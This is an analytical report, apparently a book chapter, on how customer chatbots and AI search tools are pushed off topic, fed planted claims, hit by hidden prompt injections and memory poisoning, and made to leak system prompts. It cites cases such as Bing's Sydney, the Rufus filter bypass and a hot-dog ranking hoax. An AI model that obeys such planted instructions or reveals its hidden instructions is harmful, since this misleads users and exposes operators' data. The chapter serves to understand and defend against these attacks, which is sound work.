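In December 2025, two years after the Chevrolet case, The Information reported that someone had persuaded a chatbot for the clothing company Gap to answer questions about intimacy products, sex toys and Nazi Germany. According to the report, the chatbot's developer, Sierra, a startup that investors had valued at $10 billion, had apologised to Gap. By 18 December, Rezolve Ai (2025), which sells competing software, had cited the report in a press release.

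Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, blamed a single "bad actor" who she said had spent about a week trying to jailbreak the chatbots of more than a dozen Sierra clients, according to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*. Sierra's abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, whose guardrails the company had "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra corrected the settings, and the chatbot stayed online.

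If this account is right, the incident involved both manipulation and misconfiguration. The same person tried similar systems from the same vendor and succeeded only where one was set up wrongly, which suggests that configuration mattered more than the attacker's skill. It also suggests that a separate detection system can keep a chatbot to its purpose where a prompt alone might not. But the account comes from Sierra, which has an interest in describing the incident as one mistake at one client rather than a weakness in its product. EMARKETER itself writes that "users", in the plural, tricked the chatbot fairly soon after its launch.

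A reporter at The Information then got off-purpose answers from two other companies' chatbots without using any tricks. Glean sells AI search software. Its chatbot recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a holiday party of about 20 people. It also responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest was injured. AutoRabit helps software developers manage their code. When the reporter asked its chatbot about psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, it suggested that first-time users take a smaller dose.

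Nothing suggests that these answers hurt anyone, and starting with a smaller dose is the more cautious advice. Still, a company that sells code-management tools had in effect advised someone on taking a drug that is illegal in most countries. Neither company had reason to test its chatbot's medical or legal answers before launch, since it never meant to offer them. A customer might also trust an answer on a business's website more than one from a general chatbot. A wrong vodka estimate could have little consequence, but bad advice about a head injury could delay treatment.

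The Glean and AutoRabit chatbots answered a plain request outside their purpose, perhaps because nobody had instructed them to refuse it. Since the request wasn't manipulative, these cases are poor evidence about manipulation.

### Computing cost and lost trust

Providers usually charge operators by the token, so an off-purpose answer costs money even when it is correct. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, a tracking answer of 100 tokens costs the parcel firm a tenth of a cent, and a computer program of 3,000 tokens costs three cents. One student's homework would add a negligible amount to the firm's bill, but a script that requests 100,000 such programs a day would add $3,000 a day.

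People seem to have used Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus in this way. Fast Company reports that Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, which people otherwise pay to use. They claimed that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to keep Rufus on the subject of shopping, and that they could get round the filter and use Claude for free. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) notes that Rufus was still answering off-topic requests in March 2026.

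That article's main story, that the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, answered coding questions until Chipotle fixed it, is harder to verify. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens* also describes developers who said they had connected Pepper to a coding tool. But a Chipotle spokeswoman said that the viral post was photoshopped, and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. Similar screenshots of a McDonald's chatbot reached 1.6 million views, and Fast Company cites an unnamed source who said that an internal investigation had found no evidence for them. The denials come from the companies or people close to them, but screenshots are easy to fake. A company can therefore be ridiculed for something its chatbot never did, and a denial is unlikely to reach everyone who saw the joke.

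Customers can also lose trust in a chatbot that goes off topic on its own. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling shoppers about its "mother", though nobody had attacked it. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* explains that the lines apparently came from scripts that people had written years earlier, which the system probably triggered when a user typed something that looked like a date of birth. After the story broke, the strange answers prompted people to test Olive's ordinary ones, and they found wrong prices, which matter more to a household on a tight budget than the remarks about a mother.

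The number of customers a company loses this way is unknown. A Qualtrics survey of 20,000 people, cited in KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket*, found that nearly one in five who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it. That figure covers every kind of failure, and most were probably unhelpful answers to questions the chatbot was meant to answer. Some companies have responded by dropping their chatbots, which Olson (2025), in *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, attributes to worries about liability and loss of control, including users who push a chatbot off topic. These companies and their customers also lose whatever the chatbot did well.

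### How OffTopicEval tests a chatbot's boundary

News reports show that chatbots answer questions outside their purpose, but not how often. To measure this, Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 invented assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt set out what the assistant could and couldn't discuss, gave it a polite fallback reply and told it to resist prompt injection. The researchers then tested 20 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model played all 21 roles and was asked three kinds of question.

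ChatGPT generated the proper questions, 50 for each assistant, and three people checked that each fell within the assistant's job. The direct off-topic questions were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from a collection of academic exams, in subjects from astronomy to accounting. For the disguised ones, another model rewrote every exam question to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the underlying problem. For the parcel firm, for example, an arithmetic problem would be worded as a query about parcels. The researchers also translated the questions into Chinese and Hindi.

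They report that on average the models failed to detect 12.24% of direct off-topic questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. These averages do not fit the detailed results. They match the three models named just before them, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, but even for those models the second number is the drop in refusals in percentage points. Their failure rate on disguised questions was about 83%. For the 12 models in the main comparison, the average failure rates in English are 30.3% for direct questions and 74.2% for disguised ones. The models therefore did considerably worse on direct questions than reported, but the broad conclusion about disguised ones still holds.

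Users who want free work from a bank's chatbot are more likely to ask for code or an essay than for answers to exam questions, so the test may overstate or understate how often real requests get through. But exam questions have known answers, which allowed Lei and colleagues to check whether the disguise made the answers worse, a comparison missing from the studies of dangerous instructions. For five models, disguising the questions as the bank helper's work lowered accuracy from between 81% and 85% to between 67% and 71%, a drop of about 12 to 14 points. Most of the disguised answers were still correct, so an attacker loses some accuracy but not much.

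### What the score means for an operator

A chatbot that refuses everything never goes off topic, and one that answers everything never turns a customer away. To reward neither, Lei and colleagues combine the two abilities in a score that they call operational safety:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the percentage of proper questions that the model accepts. R is the percentage of off-topic questions that it refuses, averaged over the direct and the disguised ones. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which stays close to the lower of the two. A chatbot that answers everything has A = 100 and R = 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

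Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of proper questions. It refused 69.73% of direct off-topic questions and 4.21% of disguised ones, so R = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97, and its score is

2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

Mistral 24B has R = (99.91 + 76.44) / 2 = 88.18 and accepted 73.14% of proper questions, which gives

2 × 73.14 × 88.18 / (73.14 + 88.18) = 79.96.

That was the best English score among the 12 models in the main comparison. But suppose that in one month the parcel firm's customers ask 10,000 proper questions and other people ask 100 off-topic ones, half of them disguised:

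| | Llama-3.3 70B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 53.93 | 79.96 |
| Proper questions refused, of 10,000 | 38 | 2,686 |
| Direct off-topic questions answered, of 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Disguised off-topic questions answered, of 50 | 48 | 12 |

Mistral would prevent 51 off-topic answers but turn away about 2,650 more customers with proper questions. Unless an off-topic answer costs the firm about 52 times as much as an unanswered customer, Llama is the better choice, although its score is 26 points lower. The firm should prefer Llama if the off-topic answer is a history essay, but perhaps not if it is medical advice or a promise that could cost thousands of pounds. The score weights the two rates equally, however rare off-topic questions are in practice, so an operator needs the separate rates and an idea of its own traffic more than the score.

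The most capable commercial models of 2025 avoided most of this trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.81% of proper questions, refused about 95% of both kinds of off-topic question, and scored 97.45. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.09. GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised questions and scored 89.04. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that all the models it tested were highly unsafe by this measure. Smaller commercial models, which operators often choose to save money, did worse. GPT-4o mini refused 35% of proper questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 63% of the disguised ones.

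Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either. Among the Qwen models, switching it on lowered the average refusal rate for direct questions in English from 74% to 50%. But Qwen-3 30B went from refusing 24% of disguised questions to refusing 93%. An operator can't assume that a setting that improves answers will also keep them on topic.

### Two remedies in the prompt

Lei and colleagues suspected that an off-topic question weakens the system prompt's influence because it comes last in the model's input. They tried adding one of two short texts after the user's message. P-ground tells the model to set aside the text above and return to the system prompt before responding. Q-ground tells it to restate the user's question as briefly as possible and respond to that version, which tends to remove wording that disguises an off-topic question. An operator's software can add either text automatically.

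The English scores changed as follows:

| Model | No remedy | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 | 57.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 |

Llama gained 23 points from restating the question and 41 from the one-sentence reminder. The reminder raised its refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of proper ones.

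The reminder did harm in other cases. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of proper questions, down from 97%, and Gemma's acceptance rate halved to 37%. Mistral did better in English but accepted only 30% of proper questions in Chinese and 19% in Hindi. The reminder tells the model to set aside the text above it, and the model may be setting aside the customer's question too. Restating the question did less harm, though it made Gemma answer more of the direct off-topic questions. An operator would have to test either remedy on its own model, in every language its customers use.

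The researchers used the same disguised questions with and without the remedies, so the gains don't show how well the remedies would work against someone who had adapted the disguise to them. They also steered activations in three small models, which raised scores by 3 to 17 points but required a separate search for good settings for each assistant.

### Whether an off-topic answer means lost control

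Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that this failure indicates its other safeguards may be failing too. If they are right, an operator should treat even a harmless off-purpose answer, such as a history essay, as a warning sign.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in two turns. They gave five models, in the role of the human-resources helper, a disguised question that each was likely to answer, and then asked further off-topic questions in the same conversation. Refusal of disguised questions fell in every model:

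| Model | Refused before | Refused after one lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69% | 3% |
| Phi-4 15B | 67% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% | 23% |
| Mistral 24B | 93% | 29% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 95% | 70% |

One off-topic answer therefore makes the next one much more likely, though Mistral and Gemma still refused about 99% of direct off-topic questions after the lapse. The effect fits models' tendency to continue a conversation the way it has been going, which Wei and colleagues used to explain some jailbreaks. In a separate test of the bank helper, several models also refused less after a few proper banking questions, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having answered any question, on topic or not.

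These experiments used only harmless questions, so they don't show a wider loss of control. To test for one, the researchers would have had to follow the off-topic answer with a request the model was trained to refuse for safety reasons, and compare the result with the same request in a fresh conversation. The limit on topics also comes from the operator's prompt, whereas the limit on unsafe requests comes from the provider's training. Son and colleagues found a similarity between two other kinds of refusal, which makes some connection possible, but they didn't examine refusals based on an operator's choice of subject.

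Claude 3.5 Haiku's results fit poorly with the claim that a model has lost control when it answers off-topic questions. The model answered 92% of the direct off-topic questions but only 22% of the disguised ones. If the claim were right, the disguised questions should have worked at least as well as the direct ones. More likely, the model treated a plain exam question as harmless and the banking disguise as suspicious. Such answers are a nuisance for the bank, but they are weak evidence about whether the model would help a poisoner.

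Lei and colleagues also cite the Air Canada case as an example of what such failures can lead to. But that chatbot's mistake was about the airline's own fares, a subject it was meant to cover, so a chatbot with a perfect score on their test could have made it. Amazon's Rufus supports the claim better. According to Fast Company, researchers saw it refuse to help find an item of clothing and then list places to get dangerous chemicals. Rufus's subject and safety boundaries did fail together, but one chatbot is not enough to show that the first failure predicts the second. An operator who sees an off-topic answer has good reason to test the chatbot's other rules, but cannot yet assume that they have failed.

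### Results from 2026

Nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval results for the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, June 2026), which examines whether chatbots follow a company's rules when several apply to one request. For example, a customer with diabetes asks a food company's chatbot which lunch to choose. One rule lets the chatbot describe products and another forbids personal medical advice, so it should describe the lunches without recommending one for diabetes. Either refusing the whole request or answering all of it is an error.

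Of 1,000 real exchanges labelled by people, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and errors were about three times as frequent in these as in the rest. For the main test, Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules between them and gave nine models 900 requests that each tested more than one rule. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 27.0% wrong and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 49.3% wrong. The average error rate was 33.1%. When the researchers split the requests so that each tested one rule, the five models they compared had error rates of only 2.4% to 4.2%.

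Seven of the nine models had the most trouble with conditional rules. A rule might require the parcel chatbot to confirm who a customer is before giving out a delivery address, and a model that has the address tends to give it too early. The low error rates on single rules suggest that recent models can mostly follow one clear restriction, and that operators now face more risk from requests that are only partly allowed. Someone could exploit this by attaching a forbidden request to a legitimate one, although the study tested ordinary-looking requests, not deliberate attacks.

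The researchers chose these requests to be difficult. When a model wrote requests from the companies' rules alone, without the researchers' method of combining rules, about 4% led to errors, against 32% with the full method in the same comparison. The 33.1% average therefore does not show how often a chatbot fails its customers. It may also be too low for the requests tested, because the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample.

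Liu and colleagues also wrote 30 such requests for each of three public chatbots offered by the American cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots mishandled 44 of the 90 requests.

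## False or slanted answers planted by third parties

When the parcel firm's chatbot gives the recipient an advertisement for a rival courier, she takes it for the firm's own advice. She doesn't know that the sender planted it, and the sender never appears in the conversation.

### From a web page to an answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search tool which courier is best for fragile parcels. The tool turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns matching pages. The tool copies text from some of them into the model's context, and the model writes an answer from it, often with links. Anyone who controls a web page can influence the answer if the search returns that page and the model uses its text.

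One way to plant a false or slanted answer is to publish false content. A courier firm could publish a ranking that puts itself first based on an invented test. If the model repeats the ranking, it is working as intended, because it is meant to answer from the pages it receives. The other way is to hide an instruction in the page's code, where visitors don't see it, telling any AI system to recommend the firm. Only the hidden instruction is a prompt injection, which works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

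If someone invented an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, it would stop hidden instructions but not the false ranking, which contains no instructions. To reject the ranking, the system would have to judge whether the page is reliable, which people also find hard.

### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The team tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in the code of pages on their own computers, so the public never came across them.

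One hidden instruction made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly. Another described a politically conservative or liberal person and ordered the chatbot to agree with that person's views. This instruction named no political topics, but the chatbot's answers often matched the person's politics on various topics. Greshake and colleagues also found that the chatbot might run further searches for evidence to support the attacker's planted claims, or show the user only some of its sources. A user who checked the links could then find genuine pages and still get a slanted picture.

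Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar instructions on a web page. In most cases, those instructions affected the rest of the conversation.

The researchers also built their own chat program on GPT-4 and gave it a simple long-term memory. A planted instruction made the model save part of the attack in that memory. After a reset, the program behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then began talking like a pirate again. The accent was harmless, but the test showed that a single exposure could affect later sessions.

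These examples were selected and reported without success rates, and companies have since replaced the systems involved. They show that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

### A journalist's invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested false content on current AI systems, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, had told him that publishing an article on his own website could be enough to change what AI tools tell other people. He therefore posted a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on his personal site. He put himself first, followed by some real reporters who had agreed to take part and some he had made up. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best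 Anything*, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a nonexistent contest in South Dakota.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking as fact. The two Google products copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, and Gizmodo left open whether Claude was better at screening out unreliable pages or just slower to pick this one up. Germain says the companies told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

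Germain had chosen an easy test, since hardly anyone searches for this subject and no other page contradicted his. The result doesn't show that one page could change an answer about Plato, and Germain expects AI tools to do well on subjects where a great many sources agree. He also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who use hula hoops. When the programme's host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview listed his fictional officers.

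Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named him as champion. He suspects this was because his claim had by then also appeared in several blogs and on the BBC's website, in an article explaining that it was untrue. If he is right, exposing a planted claim can help it spread.

When Gizmodo asked later, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, after some prompting, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. These answers are weak evidence of a general fix, because the systems could by then find accurate reports about the hoax.

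Germain also found companies using the method on more serious subjects. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI answers to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came from press releases promoting the companies ranked at the top. As with the hot dogs, few independent writers have covered these narrow questions, but someone who trusts the answers could lose money or be harmed by a treatment.

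Invented medical facts can spread in the same way. The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease called bixonimania, and Scientific American's *The fake disease that fooled AI* describes how chatbots picked it up and repeated it to users.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of them, ChatGPT cited a list from a company's own website in which the company had ranked itself first. The share of answers that companies successfully slanted may be different, because a system can cite a list without recommending the company that wrote it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that brands which ranked themselves first were missing from 83% of the AI answers that used their pages. The companies may still have slanted some of those answers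 through the competitors they chose to list.

Google has also extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Sites that break the rule can lose their place in the search results or disappear from them, according to Ferra.ru's *Google ужесточил правила против манипуляций в ИИ-поиске*. In *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026), Google's John Mueller predicts that the company's systems will eventually catch up with such lists, which implies that they had not yet done so in October 2026.

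### Hidden instructions on the public web

Hidden instructions are easier to count than false claims, because many contain recognisable phrases. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 such phrases, and added pages from two services that scan the internet. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about the attack. This left 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

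Most of the instructions had nothing to do with selling. Many would make a program that copies the page produce garbage, and others forbade AI systems to use the content or were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to improve someone's reputation. These included 1,040 that promoted content or a product and 502 that demanded a positive review (some did both). Another 48 promoted a job candidate, like the CV in David C's example. Fewer people were involved than there were instructions, since all 542 demands to cite a page as a source came from two sites.

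To find out whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them, covering all purposes, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and people checked every result:

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) |
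| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) |
| Closed commercial models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) |

The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when the software stripped a page to plain text (8% for the small models), but only 1.1% when they received the page's code. The code contains signs that a passage is hidden, such as a comment marker or a tiny font, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. The 1.1% figure overstates the improvement, though, because code is much longer than plain text and some models failed to produce any usable summary.

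In the main collection, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction. If closed commercial models summarised pages chosen at random, they would follow such an instruction roughly once in 20 million summaries. But people don't choose pages at random, and someone comparing products is far more likely to reach a page whose owner wants to sell one. That owner needs to influence only the people who are about to buy.

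The count is a minimum because the search could miss instructions in other languages or with unfamiliar wording, and could not find instructions that a site shows only to AI systems. The test did not separate results by purpose, so its success rates may not apply to promotion. Models might follow an order to praise a product more often than an order to print random numbers, because praise fits more naturally into a summary.

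Google scanned several monthly archives of the web, each with two to three billion pages. Its software looked for known phrases, Gemini classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Google found businesses trying to make AI assistants promote them, in one case with text that search-optimisation software seemed to have written. It also reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google labels only instructions to steal data or destroy files as malicious, so the rise does not show that planted advertising is growing.

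### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style, and apply them in later conversations. A planted web page affects an answer only if the search returns it, but an entry that the page adds to an assistant's memory can affect answers long afterwards, including ones unrelated to the page.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. A website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled message, which contains both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this text as though the user had written it, so even a model that always gives users more authority than web pages could obey the instruction.

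Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind. The messages came from 31 legitimate companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Some messages contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to a website.

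These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later recommendations changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The 50 messages are good evidence that ordinary companies want to influence assistants this way, but only weakly suggest that they have succeeded.

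### What users can notice

A reader who opened the source page would usually not see the planted instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of 15,387 planted instructions were invisible to human visitors, and they confirmed only 236 as visible. Most of those in neither group had disappeared by the time they checked.

A model's own warning might help, but the commercial models flagged the planted text in only about a quarter of their runs. In six runs across the whole test, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

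False content is easier to check because readers can see it. Anyone who opened Germain's page would have seen that Germain, whom it named as hot-dog champion, had written it himself. But he argues in Scientific American that people seldom follow the links, and says that Google now sends up to 70% fewer visitors to other sites for certain kinds of search. This means that fewer people see who wrote a page, though it doesn't prove that they believe what they read. Pierre-Louis adds that even when she opens a link, she often can't find the passage the summary came from.

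Greshake and colleagues expected people to trust false or slanted answers too much because models sound confident and seem impartial. They thought the risk was greatest when the source is long or in a foreign language. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users, and neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Microsoft measured whether people notice a slanted answer.

A planted memory is hard to trace to its cause, since the user may have clicked the button weeks before asking for a recommendation. Users of Microsoft's Copilot can open the list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but Microsoft doubts that most users would know how to check, even if they suspected something was wrong.

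## What a successful manipulation exposes about the system

The sender who planted an advertisement in a parcel note had to guess how the firm's chatbot would treat it. A successful manipulation can replace such guesses with knowledge. An answer may reveal the chatbot's hidden instructions, the rules of a filter, the tools and data within its reach, or a fault in the website around it. At the parcel firm, the gains and losses might look like this:

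| What comes to light | What the attacker gains | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The exact rules, and any figures or passwords that someone pasted in with them | The secrecy of its compensation limit, and at worst whatever a password protects |
| A filter's rules | A good idea of what it blocks and what it lets through | Part of the filter's value until the firm changes it |
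| Tools and data | The names of the tools, the details they accept and perhaps other people's records | Its customers' privacy |
| Faults in the website | A way into accounts that no longer requires fooling the model | Control of those accounts and of the data behind them |

### Bing Chat's confidential rules

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and at first limited it to a small group of testers. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, used a direct prompt injection to make the chatbot print its initial instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023).

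Willison (2023) reproduced some of the rules. They gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney, which it was not to disclose, and barred it from writing jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians. If a user asked to see or change the rules, the chatbot was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent". But the rules were part of the model's input text, and repeating text is one of the easiest things for a language model to do. The confidentiality rule was also part of that text, and no separate mechanism enforced it.

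A model can also invent a convincing set of rules, so one person's screenshots would have been weak evidence. MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* reports that another student, Marvin von Hagen, confirmed Liu's findings with a different method, posing as a developer at OpenAI. Microsoft then confirmed that the rules were genuine. Its spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston told The Verge, in *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*, that they were part of "an evolving list of controls" and that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project.

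Few leaks get that kind of confirmation. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection that is still being updated, contains what its maintainers describe as the full instructions for much newer products, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro. Unless the companies confirm these texts, a reader can't tell which are exact, which are out of date and which a model partly made up.

The published Bing rules contained no passwords or customer records, so the leak did Microsoft little harm beyond exposing a code name and causing some embarrassment. It revealed more about the weakness of using written rules to control a chatbot. If a user could get the chatbot to break its confidentiality rule, the other rules in the same text might fail too.

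### What makes a leaked prompt dangerous

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It adds that attackers can work out many of a chatbot's restrictions by using it and watching how it responds, even if they never see the prompt's wording.

If the parcel firm's prompt contains only instructions to be polite and stick to tracking, prices and redelivery, someone who reads it learns no more than they would from using the chatbot for ten minutes.

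Suppose a developer has also pasted the password for the parcel database into the prompt. An attacker who gets the prompt may be able to connect to the database directly until the firm changes the password, even if the firm fixes the chatbot.

Leaking a prompt that contains no password can be just as serious if the prompt's instructions are the only barrier to the data. The firm might instruct the chatbot to show a parcel's record only to someone who gives the right postcode, while the lookup tool returns any record the model requests. An attacker who reads the leaked prompt learns which rule to get around. But the weakness existed before the leak, and an attacker could have found it by chance without reading the prompt.

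OWASP warns that if a bank's prompt mentions a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, attackers could use this information to exceed the limit. They could do so only if the model is what enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects transfers over the limit, the bank could publish the figure without weakening the control.

The parcel firm's compensation limit is a harder case, because customers can exploit the figure even when other software enforces it. Say the limit is £60 and customers with small claims usually accept £20. If 300 of them read a leaked prompt and each demand £60, the firm pays an extra £12,000 even though no one exceeds the limit. To prevent this, the firm would have to keep the figure out of the prompt and let a separate program decide each claim. Customers could then no longer get the figure by asking the model for it, but they could still learn something from which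 claims succeed.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in August 2026 and renamed this one "hidden context exposure". The new name also covers developers' instructions, policy documents and tool descriptions. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that people can discover all of this material. They should store no credentials in it and never rely on it alone to decide who may do what.

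The severity of a leak therefore depends on what the hidden text contains and what relies on it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a company that trains programmers in security, rates such leaks anywhere from informational to critical. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), a security advisory from July, concerns a program that organisations install to give people a chat window for language models. The program sent administrators' system prompts to the browsers of ordinary users, who could read them without manipulating anything. The advisory rates the loss of confidentiality as high and gives the flaw 6.5 out of 10, the same score whatever the prompt contains. But an installation loses almost nothing if its prompt only asks the model to be polite, and may have a much bigger problem than the score suggests if its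 prompt contains a password.

Hidden context exposure ranks eighth on OWASP's 2026 list, one place lower than system prompt leakage did in 2025. The ranking mostly reflects practitioners' judgement about priorities, since their votes made up 75% of it and data from 6,639 recorded incidents made up the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project's leaders advise developers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks".

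### Secrecy and publication

If people are going to find a model's instructions anyway, a company could publish them. xAI started doing so in May 2025, two months before Grok's antisemitic posts. On 14 May, somebody changed the instructions of the Grok account on X without authorisation. Grok then generated replies stating that its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide" as real, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and it published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

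That episode is an argument for openness. Users had good reason to want to know that someone had slipped a political claim into the instructions, and they found out partly because the chatbot repeated it.

Publishing a prompt also lets outsiders check a fix. In July 2025 xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said and matched its answer to it. The company changed the prompt and posted the new version on GitHub. Willison could therefore read the text himself instead of relying on the company's description, and he picked out the line that seemed most relevant, which told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

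A published prompt doesn't prove which instructions a live system receives. A software update, for example, accidentally restored the instructions behind the "MechaHitler" posts. Someone reading a prompt on GitHub can't see that kind of mistake in the software that assembles the model's input.

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. These prompts don't apply to models that other businesses rent, and Willison noticed that the published versions leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no comparable openness about leading models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The European Union's code of practice for AI providers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on the model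 and to explain there how the model should rank conflicting instructions.

Firms have reasonable grounds for keeping a prompt secret. Its exact wording helps attackers tailor their attempts, competitors can copy a prompt that took months to refine, and a firm may not want its customers to see every internal rule. Secrecy probably slows down some attackers, but OWASP does not measure by how much. Finding out would require an experiment in which people attack the same chatbot with and without seeing its prompt.

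Developers who expect a prompt to stay secret are more likely to put something in it that shouldn't be there. Secrecy can also hide instructions that work against users. If the parcel firm told its chatbot to discourage valid claims, customers would have a much stronger interest in reading that instruction than the rule about politeness.

The argument for publishing a prompt is therefore strongest for a chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about politics, health or the news. It is weaker for a parcel firm, whose prompt few people would read, but the firm would still be wise to write it as if planning to publish it. Anthropic's partial publication seems a sensible compromise, whatever the company's reasons, because users can read how the chatbot is supposed to behave without also getting a list of its tools.

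### Filters, tools and other people's records

Some operators write their filtering rules into the system prompt. OWASP's example is an instruction to answer every request about another user with a stock refusal. Anyone who has read that instruction can tell the refusal apart from an ordinary failure to understand the question.

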